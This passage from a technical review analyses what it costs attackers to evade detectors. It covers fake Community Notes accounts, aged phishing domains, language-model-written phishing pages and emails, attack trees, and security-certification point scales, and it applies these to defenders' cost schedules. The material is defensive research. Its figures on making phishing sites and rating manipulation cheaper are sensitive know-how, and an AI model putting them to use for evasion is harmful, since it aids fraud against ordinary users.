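Account upkeep makes up 98% of this cost, so Selvam and colleagues conclude that defenders should make attackers use more accounts. If X counted ratings only from a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 accounts per rating and pay around $3,000. X has since introduced a check based on this idea.

The $30.50 estimate leaves out two parts of the attack. Each simulated account rated 100 old notes to establish its supposed politics, but the formula includes only the final rating. An account must also be at least six months old to rate notes, but the formula includes one month of phone service and has no term for the wait.

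| What the estimate includes | Accounts | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of phone service and the 10 final ratings | $30 | $0.50 | $30.50 |
| The same, plus 100 earlier ratings per account | $30 | $50.50 | $80.50 |
| The same, with six months of phone service | $180 | $50.50 | $230.50 |

In the second row, the ratings cost more than the accounts. The conclusion that upkeep dominates therefore holds only if the attacker automates the ratings or pays for the phone plans throughout the six months. An attacker who adds the phone number at the end could avoid most of the expense of the plans, but not the wait. Buying accounts that are already old enough would remove the wait, but the model doesn't include their price.

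### Spreading one aged domain over several campaigns

Some costs arise once and others return with every attack. A phisher pays for an aged domain once, but has to send new messages for each campaign. If F is the one-off cost, r is the cost that returns each time and N is the number of campaigns, the average cost per campaign is

F / N + r

Take Sable Squirrel's average price of $2,700 for the domain, and suppose each campaign costs another $50.

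| Campaigns on the same domain | Share of the domain's price | Average cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,700 | $2,750 |
| 5 | $540 | $590 |
| 10 | $270 | $320 |
| 50 | $54 | $104 |

Buying a new $10 domain for every campaign would bring the average cost to $60 per campaign. The aged domain would have to last 270 campaigns to match that, so a phisher who buys it must expect it to earn more. If it lasts 10 campaigns, each one must bring in at least $260 more than it would on a new domain.

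Browsers may block the domain long before the tenth campaign. Suppose that after each campaign there is a probability q that the domain is still usable. The expected number of campaigns is then

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

and the long-run average cost per campaign is F × (1 − q) + r. If half the domains survive each campaign, a domain lasts for two campaigns on average, and each costs $1,400. If 90% survive, the average cost is $320. A defender who blocks whole domains quickly therefore makes aged domains less attractive, even without changing their price.

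Attackers reuse old domains. The blocklist used by Moura and colleagues contained 137,880 phishing addresses on 25,389 .nl domains, or about five per domain, though several addresses may belong to one campaign. In late 2025, Sable Squirrel also began to control malware through many of its streaming domains. By contrast, 96.5% of the new .nl domains were deleted or not renewed. These domains cost only a few euros, so their owners had little reason to keep them.

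An attacker who reuses a Community Notes account to spread its cost over many notes may lose the account sooner, because accounts that keep rating the same notes together become easier to detect. One of X's safeguards also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.

The same averaging doesn't work well for waiting time. If a phisher ages a domain for 183 days and uses it for 10 campaigns, the average wait is 18.3 days per campaign. But the phisher has to wait the full 183 days before the first campaign and no extra time before the other nine.

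### What AI speeds up

AI mainly reduces labour time. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent measurements for phishing pages. The researchers asked 14 language models to imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, then tested whether each page could capture and store a password. GPT 5 took 93 seconds and cost $0.71 per page, while a Gemini model took 22 seconds and cost $0.002.

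Many of the pages didn't work. Of those that displayed properly, 38.7% passed the whole test, compared with 57.8% of 64 phishing kits that criminals had used. GPT 4.1 did much better, with 86% to 94%. Most pages weren't close copies either. People who compared them with the originals rated their similarity 2.02 out of 5 on average.

Failed attempts add little time. At a success rate of 38.7%, an attacker needs 1 / 0.387, or about 2.6, attempts on average. At GPT 5's speed and price, these take four minutes, plus the time to test each page, and cost $1.83. Ji and colleagues left out hosting and domain registration, so these figures cover only writing the pages.

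Phishing emails are also cheap to write. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that an AI-written email tailored to one person costs between $0.002 and $0.004. That looks too low given the prices the paper quotes. At $30 per million tokens (the word fragments that models produce), $0.004 pays for only 133 tokens, or about 100 words, before counting the prompt. The true cost may be several times higher, but it would still be a few cents at most.

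AI saves phishers less than it appears to, because many of them didn't build their own pages before AI. LabHost, a service that police shut down in 2024, rented out sites imitating 170 organizations for an average of $249 a month, according to Moura and colleagues. For LabHost's customers, AI mainly replaces a subscription rather than days of programming.

AI also doesn't make a domain older. Suppose a phisher needs four hours to build a page and 183 days to age a domain, and AI cuts the four hours to four minutes. Preparation then takes 98% less time if the phisher needs only the page, but just 0.09% less if the phisher also needs the aged domain. AI therefore widens the gap between quick and slow edits, unless it also makes old websites easier to hijack.

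The phishing study's schedule wouldn't reflect any of this, because it assigns 1 unit to anything an attacker can do within a day. A schedule measured in hours would have to change, and each figure would need a date and the name of the tool used. Even *PhishGen*, from October 2026, relies partly on models released in 2025. Prices need dates too. Phishers once got many of their domains free from Freenom, which stopped giving them away after Meta sued it. But a six-month age requirement means the same wait in any year and with any tool, until the detector's developer changes the rule.

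## Turning lengths of time into costs that can be added

Allagan and colleagues sort edits by how long they take, from "hours to days" up to "weeks to months". They then replace the times with costs of 1, 3 and 4 for a single step and add up the costs of all the edits in an attack. Adding the costs makes sense only if their relative sizes are right, as well as their order. For example, an edit that costs 4 has to be as hard for the attacker as four edits that cost 1 each.

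### Why adding needs more than a ranking

Ranking individual edits by cost isn't enough to determine which attack costs less, because an attack can combine several edits. Suppose an attacker can get past a classifier either with one slow edit that costs 4, or with a quick edit and a medium edit that cost 1 and 3. Both attacks cost 4. If the slow edit cost 10, the two-edit attack would cost less, and if it cost 3.5, the slow edit would cost less, yet the ranking of the three edits is the same in every case. Adding 1 to every cost also breaks the tie, because the two-edit attack includes the extra 1 twice and now costs 6, while the slow edit costs 5. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change how the attacks compare.

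A job that takes s days, followed by one that takes t days, takes s + t days in total. For costs to add up in the same way, the cost c of a length of time has to satisfy

c(s + t) = c(s) + c(t)

If c(t) is the cost of a job that takes time t, the costs of two jobs should add up to the cost of one job that takes as long as both together. If longer jobs never cost less than shorter ones, this holds for all lengths of time only when c(t) = k × t, where k is a constant. If one day costs 1, three weeks should cost 21 and six months about 183.

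The phishing schedule compresses time far more than that. Raising domain age from −1 to +1 probably takes six months and costs 8 units. Fixing the links, the form address, the certificate and a hyphen in the domain name also costs 8 units, at 2 each, though a phisher could probably do all four in an afternoon. If the attack needs a fifth edit of this kind, the edits cost 10 units, so the search selects the six-month change to domain age instead.

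The search limit of 18 units is just as hard to convert back into time. It allows nine full surface edits, which might take a day, or two full infrastructure edits and one surface edit, which might take half a year.

The compression has little effect on the study's main result, because hardly any sites survive a budget of 4 when the classifier uses all 30 features. It would matter more for a classifier that quick edits barely affect, because the attacker would then have to choose between many small jobs and one long wait.

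Allagan and colleagues don't claim that difficulty is proportional to time, and there is some reason to compress the differences between long times. If a phisher's attack lasts three days, an edit that finishes two weeks late is as useless as one that finishes four months late. That justifies setting a deadline, but it doesn't explain why a useless edit should cost the same as four useful ones.

### Labour adds up, but waits can overlap

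Hours of work add up across edits. If one edit takes an hour and another takes two, the attacker needs three hours of labour in total. Hiring a second person finishes the work sooner but doesn't reduce that total. Waiting times don't necessarily add up, because several waits can run at once.

Suppose a phisher starts with a new domain and needs 180 days to age it, 60 days to earn a traffic ranking and one hour to get a certificate. All three can be ready in about 180 days if the phisher registers the domain on day 0, starts building traffic by day 120 and gets the certificate on the last day. Adding the three times gives 240 days and an hour because the sum ignores the overlap.

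If edit i takes lᵢ hours of labour and has a wait of wᵢ days, then

Total labour = l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ

Days until ready = the largest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

The second formula assumes that every wait can start on day 0 and that the labour is short enough to fit around the waits.

This means that two slow features may delay an attacker no longer than one does. Under the base schedule, raising both domain age and traffic from −1 to +1 costs 16 units, twice as much as raising one of them. In the example, a classifier that checks both makes the phisher do more work but doesn't delay the attack any further. To make the total delay the sum of the two waits, the defender would have to stop them from overlapping, for instance by counting only visitors who arrive after the domain is 180 days old. The attack would then take 240 days to prepare.

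### The cheapest attack under three rules

The choice of rule can change which attack looks cheapest. Suppose an invented classifier accepts a phishing site if the attacker carries out any one of these plans:

| Plan | Waits | Labour | Sum of waits | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age the domain | 180 days | 10 minutes | 180 days | 180 days |
| Raise the traffic ranking | 60 days | 5 hours | 60 days | 60 days |
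| Get a Google listing, incoming links and a reputation score | 30 days each | 20 hours | 90 days | 30 days |

Raising the traffic ranking has the smallest sum of waits, but the attacker would finish sooner by getting the listing, links and reputation score, because those three waits overlap and only the longest one determines the total time.

A more realistic attacker has a deadline and wants to do as little work as possible before it. The deadline is the time available for preparation plus the attack window. With 200 days, this attacker ages the domain, which takes ten minutes of work. With 90 days, the traffic ranking is the best option, and with 45 days, only the plan with three 30-day waits is fast enough. With 20 days, none of the plans works.

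An advantage of the longest-wait rule is that its choice of plan depends only on how the waits are ranked. Replacing them with any other numbers in the same order leaves the longest wait the longest. If Allagan and colleagues had used this rule, they would have been right that a ranking of edits is enough to find the lowest-cost attack. But the rule ignores the amount of work, so an attack with one quick edit would look no easier than an attack with thirty such edits.

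The deadline rule accounts for both labour and waiting, and it needs no new algorithm when waits can overlap. The program deletes every edit whose wait exceeds the deadline, then runs the usual uniform-cost search with hours of labour as the costs. Repeating the search with different deadlines gives the best options without anyone having to decide how many hours of work a day of waiting is worth. Here the options are 10 minutes of work and 180 days of waiting, 5 hours and 60 days, and 20 hours and 30 days.

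The strict schedule partly applies this rule, because it forbids the slowest edits. But it still adds up the costs of the slow edits it allows, and where those costs represent waiting time, the waits could also overlap.

### Attack trees

Waits can't always overlap, because some steps depend on others. A phisher can't get a certificate for a domain before registering it. Security analysts often draw such dependencies as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the individual actions at the bottom. In the oldest version, branches join at either an OR, where the attacker needs only one of them, or an AND, where the attacker needs them all.

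*Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gives precise rules for a third kind of join, SAND, where the attacker has to complete all the branches in a fixed order. SAND lets an analyst distinguish steps that may run in parallel from steps that have to follow one another. The shortest possible attack time is the smallest branch time for an OR, the largest for an AND, and the sum of the branch times for a SAND.

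Costs in money or labour combine differently from elapsed time. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) defines the cheapest attack as the one with the smallest sum of step costs, so the costs of parallel steps are added too.

| Join | What the attacker needs | Calendar time | Labour or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Any one branch | Smallest | Smallest |
| AND | All branches, in any order or at once | Largest | Sum |
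| SAND | All branches, in order | Sum | Sum |

Jhawar and colleagues work through an attack on a file server. One route has three steps that have to follow one another and take 3, 5 and 7 units of time. The other route exploits two flaws in the login software, which take 8 and 9 units and can run in parallel. The shortest attack time is

min(3 + 5 + 7, max(8, 9)) = min(15, 9) = 9

so the route through the login software is faster. If a single attacker has to work on one flaw at a time, that route takes 8 + 9 = 17 units, and the three-step route is faster at 15. The individual times are the same in both calculations. What matters is whether they stand for something that can run unattended.

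The same method works for preparing a phishing site. Suppose a new site needs 14 days to get a Google listing and then another 60 days to get a traffic ranking, while its domain ages for 180 days. The listing and the ranking form a SAND that takes 74 days. The AND that joins them to the domain age takes the larger of 74 and 180, so the site is ready after 180 days. If the detector required a domain age of only 60 days, the site would be ready after 74 days, when it gets its traffic ranking.

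An analyst who calculates labour and calendar time separately can describe an attack that doesn't exist. Among the three plans for the invented classifier, the least labour is 10 minutes and the shortest wait is 30 days, but no plan has both. At each OR, the analyst has to keep every combination of labour and time that no other branch beats on both.

An attack tree can also overcount an action that serves several purposes. Jhawar and colleagues count an action twice if it appears twice in the tree. That makes sense for sending two messages, but a phisher who hijacks an old website gets both its domain age and its visitors from a single break-in. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* lets branches share a step, which fits this case better.

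Real waits also vary in length. Jhawar and colleagues describe earlier work by Arnold and colleagues that replaces a single time with the probability of finishing by each date. This matters for parallel waits, because the attacker has to wait for the slowest. Suppose two waits are each equally likely to take 10 or 30 days, independently of each other. Each takes 20 days on average, but both finish within 10 days only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the attacker waits 30 days, so the average until both are done is

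¼ × 10 + ¾ × 30 = 25 days

Using the average of each wait would make the attack look five days faster than it is. It would also hide the risk of missing a deadline. If the attacker had 20 days, three out of four such attacks would not be ready in time.

### Points for time in product certification

Certifiers of security products were converting time into points long before the phishing study. Common Criteria (2022) is the current edition of the method laboratories use to evaluate products such as smartcards against an international standard. It rates the difficulty of an attack, or "attack potential", by adding up points for five factors. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) contains corrections to the method.

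| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; each further month adds 3 points until the fourth (13) and then 2 until the sixth (17); anything longer scores 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
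| Window of opportunity (access to the product) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

An attacker with "Basic" potential can carry out an attack that totals 0 to 9 points. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19) and High (20 to 24). Even an attacker with High potential cannot carry out an attack that totals 25 points or more.

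Common Criteria includes a worked example about guessing a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and the system bans runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. In the worst case, the user picks only four digits, which allows

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 pass numbers

after removing the 14 runs. On average, the attacker has to try half of them, or 2,513. The terminal locks for an hour after six failed attempts but resets its count every five minutes, so a careful attacker can make five attempts every five minutes, or 60 an hour. The attack takes 2,513 / 60, or about 42 hours.

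That is more than a day but less than a week, which scores 1 point. A layman can do it with standard equipment and public information, which adds no points. The worked example gives a total of 1, which is correct if access to the terminal is unlimited. But it also describes the access as "easy", which would add another point, though the attack would still be in the lowest band.

Most of the 42 hours is waiting time imposed by the lock. If an attempt takes three seconds, an attacker could make 2,513 of them in about two hours without the lock, for a score of 0. The lock therefore makes the attack 20 times as long but adds only one point to the score. Each terminal locks separately, so an attacker who can use several may avoid even that increase. With ten terminals in parallel, the attack takes about four hours.

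If an attack can't finish in time, the evaluator treats it as impossible and gives it no points. For example, if a product changes its secret key every week and the attack needs two weeks, the window of opportunity is "none". The infinite costs in the strict schedule follow the same idea, but they apply to a whole group of features, whereas the evaluator decides for a particular product and attack.

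### Finding an attack and repeating it

The first person to break a smartcard may need months, while the next can follow instructions. The general method gives both a single score, but the European version for smartcards scores them separately. In the draft of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "identification" covers finding the attack and demonstrating that it works. "Exploitation" covers a different attacker repeating it on another card with full instructions. The evaluator adds the two scores.

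Suppose an expert spends three weeks finding an attack, using restricted documents and specialized equipment, and a proficient attacker can then repeat it in five hours. Each needs at most a few cards and no special test samples.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 | Five hours | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
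| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | Only the instructions | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 cards | 0 | Fewer than 10 cards | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Total | | 13 | | 9 |

The attack scores 22 points. Under the smartcard bands, a score of 21 to 24 means the card resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential. If better instructions reduce the time needed to repeat the attack to under an hour, the total falls to 19 and the card's rating drops to Basic. If finding the attack had taken two months instead of three weeks, the total would have been 24 and the rating would have stayed the same.

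Separating the two phases is useful because many attackers can repeat an attack that someone else found. ENISA assumes the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything, but acknowledges that rival criminals may not share. The phishing study's MEC is closer to the cost of repeating an attack, because it includes the edits but not the work of finding out which edits will succeed.

The smartcard rules still don't spread the cost of finding an attack over later uses. An attack that criminals repeat a thousand times gets the same points for identification as one they use once, although the one-off cost per use is a thousand times smaller. The one exception is that certifiers eventually stop counting the time it took to develop a new technique for an attack.

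In the smartcard rules, the deadline also depends on the situation. An attack that takes a week is "not practical" if the bank deactivates the keys on a lost card within days, but even a year-long attack may be worthwhile if the card contains a key that opens the whole system.

### Where the points rest on convention

An important advantage of the point systems over the phishing schedule is that evaluators work out how long the whole attack takes before converting that time into points. Five one-hour steps count as five hours, which scores 0 under the general method because it is less than a day. The phishing schedule converts each edit separately and adds the results, so five one-hour edits total at least 5 units. That is more than it assigns to moving an infrastructure feature one step, which takes several weeks.

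ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a draft for products such as payment terminals, allows evaluators to add up the hours of each step but not the points. Adding the points would count the same tools and expertise several times.

The number of points for a given time is much harder to justify. Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The smartcard values come from evaluation experience and industry advice. The resulting scales have quite different shapes.

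| Time | Phishing study, one step | Common Criteria | Smartcards, finding | Smartcards, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 days | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 weeks | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 months | 4 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The columns use different units, so only the growth within each one is meaningful. Going from three weeks to three months multiplies the Common Criteria points by 2.5 and the smartcard points by less than two, while the phishing cost doesn't change. The Common Criteria scale is the closest to proportional to time, adding roughly a point a week for the first month and then three points a month until the fourth. Two one-month jobs scored separately would total 8 points, close to the 7 points for a single two-month job.

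Adding points for time to points for expertise also sets an exchange rate between them. Under the general method, an expert who needs a week scores 6 + 1 = 7, and a layman who needs two months scores 0 + 7 = 7. The table rates these attacks as equally difficult but contains no evidence that they are. Under Common Criteria, expertise can replace time, and evaluators are told to use the less expensive combination for carrying out the attack. Finding that combination depends on the exchange rate being about right.

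Waiting time also has to be converted before it can be added to labour. The security-box rules define a day as 8 hours and a week as 40, and evaluators count hours of labour in full. When nobody has to be present, such as while glue hardens or a computer runs, they divide the elapsed hours by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person only eight.

Someone who works on an attack for a normal week puts in 40 hours, which counts as one week. A computer that runs unattended for the same seven days, including the weekend, counts as 168 / 3 = 56 hours, which is over the one-week limit and scores an extra point in each phase. The rules therefore rate the week of waiting as harder than the week of work. For a phisher, the week of work would usually be harder, since a domain can age while its owner does something else.

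Another weakness of the smartcard method is that it hardly accounts for attacks that combine several flaws, according to O'Donoghue (2026) in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation for an industry group that certifies secure devices. One example is an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone chip, which required four vulnerabilities. O'Donoghue also argues that evaluators use the method on products it was never meant for because few accepted alternatives exist.

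O'Donoghue rates each of the four flaws at 6 to 8 points for identification, based on one expert with standard equipment working for up to a week or a month. The smartcard table gives slightly more, 8 points for a week (2 + 5 + 1) or 9 for a month (3 + 5 + 1). If each flaw takes just under a week, finding all four takes just under a month, so the whole attack scores 9, one point more than finding a single flaw. Adding the four scores instead would count the same expert's skill four times and give 32, enough for the highest rating before anyone had repeated the attack.

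Points for elapsed time also go out of date as tools improve, and O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic for this factor. If an agent cut a three-week search for a flaw to five hours, the score would fall from 4 to 0 under the general method, but only from 3 to 1 under the scores for finding a smartcard attack.

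## Costs assigned by expert judgement

Most attack-cost schedules rely on expert judgement because nobody has timed or priced the edits. That judgement can be badly wrong. The phishing study, for example, listed a DNS record among the features that take weeks to months to change, though creating one takes minutes. Such a mistake may not affect a classifier at all or may ruin it, depending on which cost is wrong and how the classifier uses it.

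### Rating 50 changes by hand

Chen and colleagues give the fullest account of how to build a schedule by judgement, for a classifier that detects malicious links on Twitter. They list five factors for an expert to consider:

- **Economic cost:** some changes require the attacker to buy or rent something, such as a server.
- **Functionality:** a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency can't remove the mining code without losing its income.
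- **Suspiciousness:** an account that posts more than 99% of users is easy to spot.
- **Direction of change:** adding an unnecessary software library to malware is easier than removing one that the malware needs.
- **Starting point:** disguising a malicious file may cost more or less than hiding an attack inside a harmless one.

Time isn't on the list of factors, although an expert could count it as an economic cost. The expert weighs the factors without a formula and rates the cost of each change as negligible, low, medium or high compared with the others.

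The Twitter data contain 25 features, most of which describe the chain of addresses that a link passes through before reaching its final page. Chen and colleagues rated increases and decreases separately, giving 50 ratings: 24 negligible, 17 low, 6 medium and 3 high. Two of the three high ratings are for changes that require more "bulletproof" servers, rented from companies that ignore complaints about abuse. The third is for reducing the distance between servers in a chain, which is hard because spammers often can't choose where their machines are.

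Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile. In explaining their method, Chen and colleagues suggest a low cost for adding domain names and a medium cost for adding server addresses, but both costs are negligible in the Twitter schedule. Perhaps spammers who already run many servers can easily add another. The schedule also gives a high cost to reducing the distance between servers but only a medium cost to reducing the number of countries they are in, although moving every server to one country does both.

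### Turning ratings into ranges

For training, each category becomes a range, which is the largest change the attacker can make to a feature, as a fraction of the feature's full scale. If xⱼ is the value of feature j, the attacker can choose any value in

[xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ]

where lⱼ is the largest decrease and hⱼ the largest increase. The model that Chen and colleagues call M2 allows changes of 12% where the cost is negligible, 6% where it is low, 3% where it is medium and none where it is high.

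Suppose a feature has a low cost to decrease and a negligible cost to increase, and its value for one link is 0.40. Under M2, the attacker can change that value to anything from 0.34 to 0.52. If a decision tree splits the data at 0.45, the attacker can put this link on either side, so the training algorithm counts the split as less reliable. The attacker cannot move the link across a split at 0.60.

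Chen and colleagues tested the finished models against an attacker who seeks the lowest total cost. Each change costs its size multiplied by a weight, and the weights are the inverse of the ranges. M2 allows a negligible-cost feature to change four times as much as a medium-cost one, so its weights are 1 for negligible, 2 for low, 4 for medium and infinity for high.

They trained 19 models in four families. Models in the same family keep the same proportions between categories but differ in the overall size of the ranges. This is the first family:

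| Model | Range for negligible, low and medium cost | Accuracy | Harmless links flagged | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| M1 | 8%, 4%, 2% | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| M2 | 12%, 6%, 3% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| M3 | 20%, 10%, 5% | 97.0% | 4.1% | 0.064 |
| M4 | 28%, 14%, 7% | 94.4% | 4.3% | 0.043 |
| M5 | 32%, 16%, 8% | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

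M2 has the largest gain in this family, costing 10.6 times as much to evade as the ordinary model. But M1 costs 9.9 times as much to evade and raises half as many false alarms as M2. On the 71,070 harmless links in the test set, the ordinary model raises about 630 false alarms, M1 about 1,460 and M2 about 2,910.

M5 has the widest ranges and is the easiest of the five specially trained models to evade, even though preparing for a stronger attacker should make a classifier harder to evade. In the second family, evasion also became easier as the ranges widened, with the gain falling from 10 times to about 5. The gain went up and down in the third family and rose in the fourth. A possible explanation for the decreases is that with wide ranges the attacker can move most links across any threshold, so the algorithm has little basis for choosing one split over another.

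Part of the 10.6 may be unrelated to the cost ratings. The ordinary model has 30 trees of up to 8 levels, while the specially trained ones have 150 of up to 24. M2 is also the best of several attempts, which tends to inflate the result.

Chen and colleagues also trained models with an older method that allows the same change to every feature and so needs no ratings. The model with the widest uniform range cost 15.6 times as much to evade as the ordinary model, well above M2's figure, but it flagged 12% of harmless links. The ratings seem to help mainly by limiting false alarms. M6, from the second family, was more accurate than the uniform model with the narrowest range, flagged half as many harmless links and cost more to evade.

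### What a tuned cost still measures

The relative sizes of the categories' ranges reflect the experts' view of which changes are harder. The overall size of the ranges is a setting, which Chen and colleagues recommend tuning for the best balance of accuracy and robustness. M2's 12% produced the most robust model in its family, but it isn't an estimate of how far spammers can change a feature, and 5% might work better on a different dataset.

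The evasion costs are equally abstract. A cost of 0.106 is enough to move one negligible-cost feature by 10.6% of its scale, or one medium-cost feature by about 2.7%. It can't be converted into hours or dollars because nobody measured the time or money either change takes.

The test also relies on the same opinions as the training. If an expert wrongly rates a change as high-cost, M2 trains on the assumption that attackers can't make it, and the simulated attacker can't make it either, so the test can't reveal the mistake.

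Chen and colleagues measured each model with the weights from all four families, which shows how much the proportions matter. M2's gain ranges from about 7 to 10.6 times. M1's gain falls from 9.9 to 5.7 times when high-cost changes become possible at the same weight as medium-cost ones. But all four sets of weights start from the same 50 ratings, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a feature were in the wrong category.

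A stronger test would use costs from another source, such as the monthly price of a bulletproof server. A defender could then compare the dollar cost of evading each model, regardless of the ranges used in training.

### A red team estimates its own attack times

Another way to estimate costs is to ask people who carry out attacks. *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (Colbert, Kott and Knachel, 2018) describes a table-top exercise at the US Army Research Laboratory about a fictional food factory. A red team, which played the attackers, proposed five ways to take over the factory's machinery and estimated each one's cost and chance of success. A blue team proposed defenses.

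The red team gave detailed times for an attack through the factory's wireless network:

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Research | 120 hours |
| Crack the Wi-Fi password | 24 hours |
| Crack the router password | 48 hours |
| Crack the network switch password | 48 hours |
| Prepare to alter the machines' commands | 4 hours |
| Total | 244 hours |

Colbert and colleagues priced every hour at $1,000, which brought the wireless attack to $244,000. But 120 of those hours are for password cracking, which a computer can do unattended, so they priced waiting time as labour. The conversion matters less for the other four attacks, because the red team gave most of those costs in dollars, mainly for research and bribes.

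The attacker's expected profit is

u = b × P − C

where b is the value of the target, P the chance of success and C the cost. The calculations set b at $1 million. Against the blue team's basic defense, the wireless attack has a 70% chance of success and costs $272,000, for an expected profit of $428,000. Coercing an employee has a 50% chance and costs $69,000, for a profit of $431,000. Coercion wins by $3,000, so cutting four hours from the wireless attack would reverse the order. Leaving out all the password cracking would raise the wireless attack's profit to $572,000.

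The value of the target matters even more. The text of the paper puts it at $100,000, but the calculations use $1 million. At $100,000, the basic defense makes all five attacks unprofitable.

Nobody carried out the attacks, so the exercise can't show whether 244 hours was a good estimate. Colbert and colleagues warn that experts' estimates may be subjective, inconsistent or unreliable, and they recommend the method only for wargames. One benefit they describe is that players have to write down their assumptions and can see where they disagree. The estimates are good enough for this purpose, but not for choosing between two attacks whose costs differ by $3,000.

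### How accurate and consistent experts are

Hannes Holm, Mathias Ekstedt and Teodor Sommestad (2013) asked 21 experts how long a professional tester would need to find a certain kind of security hole in a company's web application. They combined the answers, giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. They estimated that 7 hours would be enough in 95% of cases if the developers had taken none of four precautions, and 53 hours if they had taken all four. The weighting is sensible, but both figures are still estimates rather than timed results.

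Test questions like these also show which experts to trust. In four surveys on computer security with 271 participants, Holm and colleagues (2014) compared people's accuracy with their experience, their self-rated expertise and how closely they agreed with the other participants. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with accuracy. Agreement did, but the average correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy, so agreement is useful evidence of accuracy but doesn't prove it.

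An expert may judge the same thing differently at different times. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates security holes from 0 to 10, partly by how difficult they are to exploit. Julia Wunder and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 people who use it and later asked 59 of them to rate the same security holes again. Of those 59, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time.

One such judgement can change a vulnerability's severity rating. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a vulnerability that anyone can exploit over the internet to take full control of a program scores 9.8 ("critical") if the rater calls the attack's complexity low, but 8.1 ("high") if the rater calls it high.

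None of these studies asked about classifier features, so their error rates may not carry over to a cost schedule. But they do suggest an easy way to check such a schedule, which is to have several experts rate each change independently and then rate some of the changes again a few months later. Chen and colleagues publish only one rating for each of their 50 changes, so readers can't tell where another expert would have disagreed.

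### How a small error can ruin a classifier

In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) prove that there may be no safe amount of error in the assumed costs. They study people who change their features to get a favorable decision, such as a loan, and a lender who must choose one classifier without seeing how people respond. The classifier adds up weighted features, and people change their features only when acceptance is worth the cost.

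Suppose qualified applicants start with a score of +1 and unqualified ones with −1, and everyone can add the same number of points. If they can add 10, qualified applicants reach 11 and unqualified ones reach 9, so a threshold of 10 separates them. If they can add 13, they reach 14 and 12, and a threshold of 13 works.

| Threshold | Everyone can add 10 points | Everyone can add 13 points |
|---|---|---|
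| 10 | No mistakes | Accepts everyone |
| 13 | Rejects everyone | No mistakes |

A lender who overestimates the cost of changes expects applicants to add fewer points than they do, and so sets the threshold too low and accepts the unqualified applicants. A lender who underestimates the cost sets the threshold too high and rejects the qualified ones. If 10% of applicants are qualified, the first mistake misclassifies 90% of applicants and the second misclassifies 10%.

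The theorem generalizes this example. Take any two different sets of costs, c₁ and c₂, where people can move further under c₁, and any number ε from 0 to ½. Then there is a population for which

- some classifier makes no mistakes under c₁, and another makes none under c₂;
- every classifier that is perfect under c₁ has an error rate of ε under c₂;
- every classifier that is perfect under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − ε under c₁.

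The printed theorem has c₂ in place of the final c₁, but the intended meaning is clear from the proof. In the proof, ε is the share of qualified people. If ε is one half, a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than a coin toss under the true costs.

Small errors in the costs don't always cause this much damage. The theorem's proof uses a population chosen to fit the error, and the smaller the error, the closer together the two groups are. In the example, the starting scores are 2 apart, so a lender who expects people to add 10 points when they can really add 10.1 can keep the threshold of 10 and still make no mistakes. For that error to be disastrous, the starting scores would have to be less than 0.1 apart.

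Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyze a less contrived population, in which each group's scores follow a bell curve. Their formula gives the extra errors from wrong costs. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, m is the distance from each group's average to the midpoint between the groups, σ is the standard deviation and e is the error in predicting how far people will move, the extra error rate is

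Φ(m/σ) − ½ [Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)]

If each group's average is two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formula gives these totals:

| Error in predicted movement, in standard deviations | Share of people misclassified |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 48.9% |

Here a small error does little harm, and a large one does almost as much as in the theorem. But when a classifier has many features, small cost errors can produce a large error in predicted movement. In some of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's graphed examples, the extra error rate rises quickly towards one half as the number of features grows.

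### Why mistakes about cheap edits matter most

Someone with a budget B who pays c for each unit of change can change a feature by

B / c

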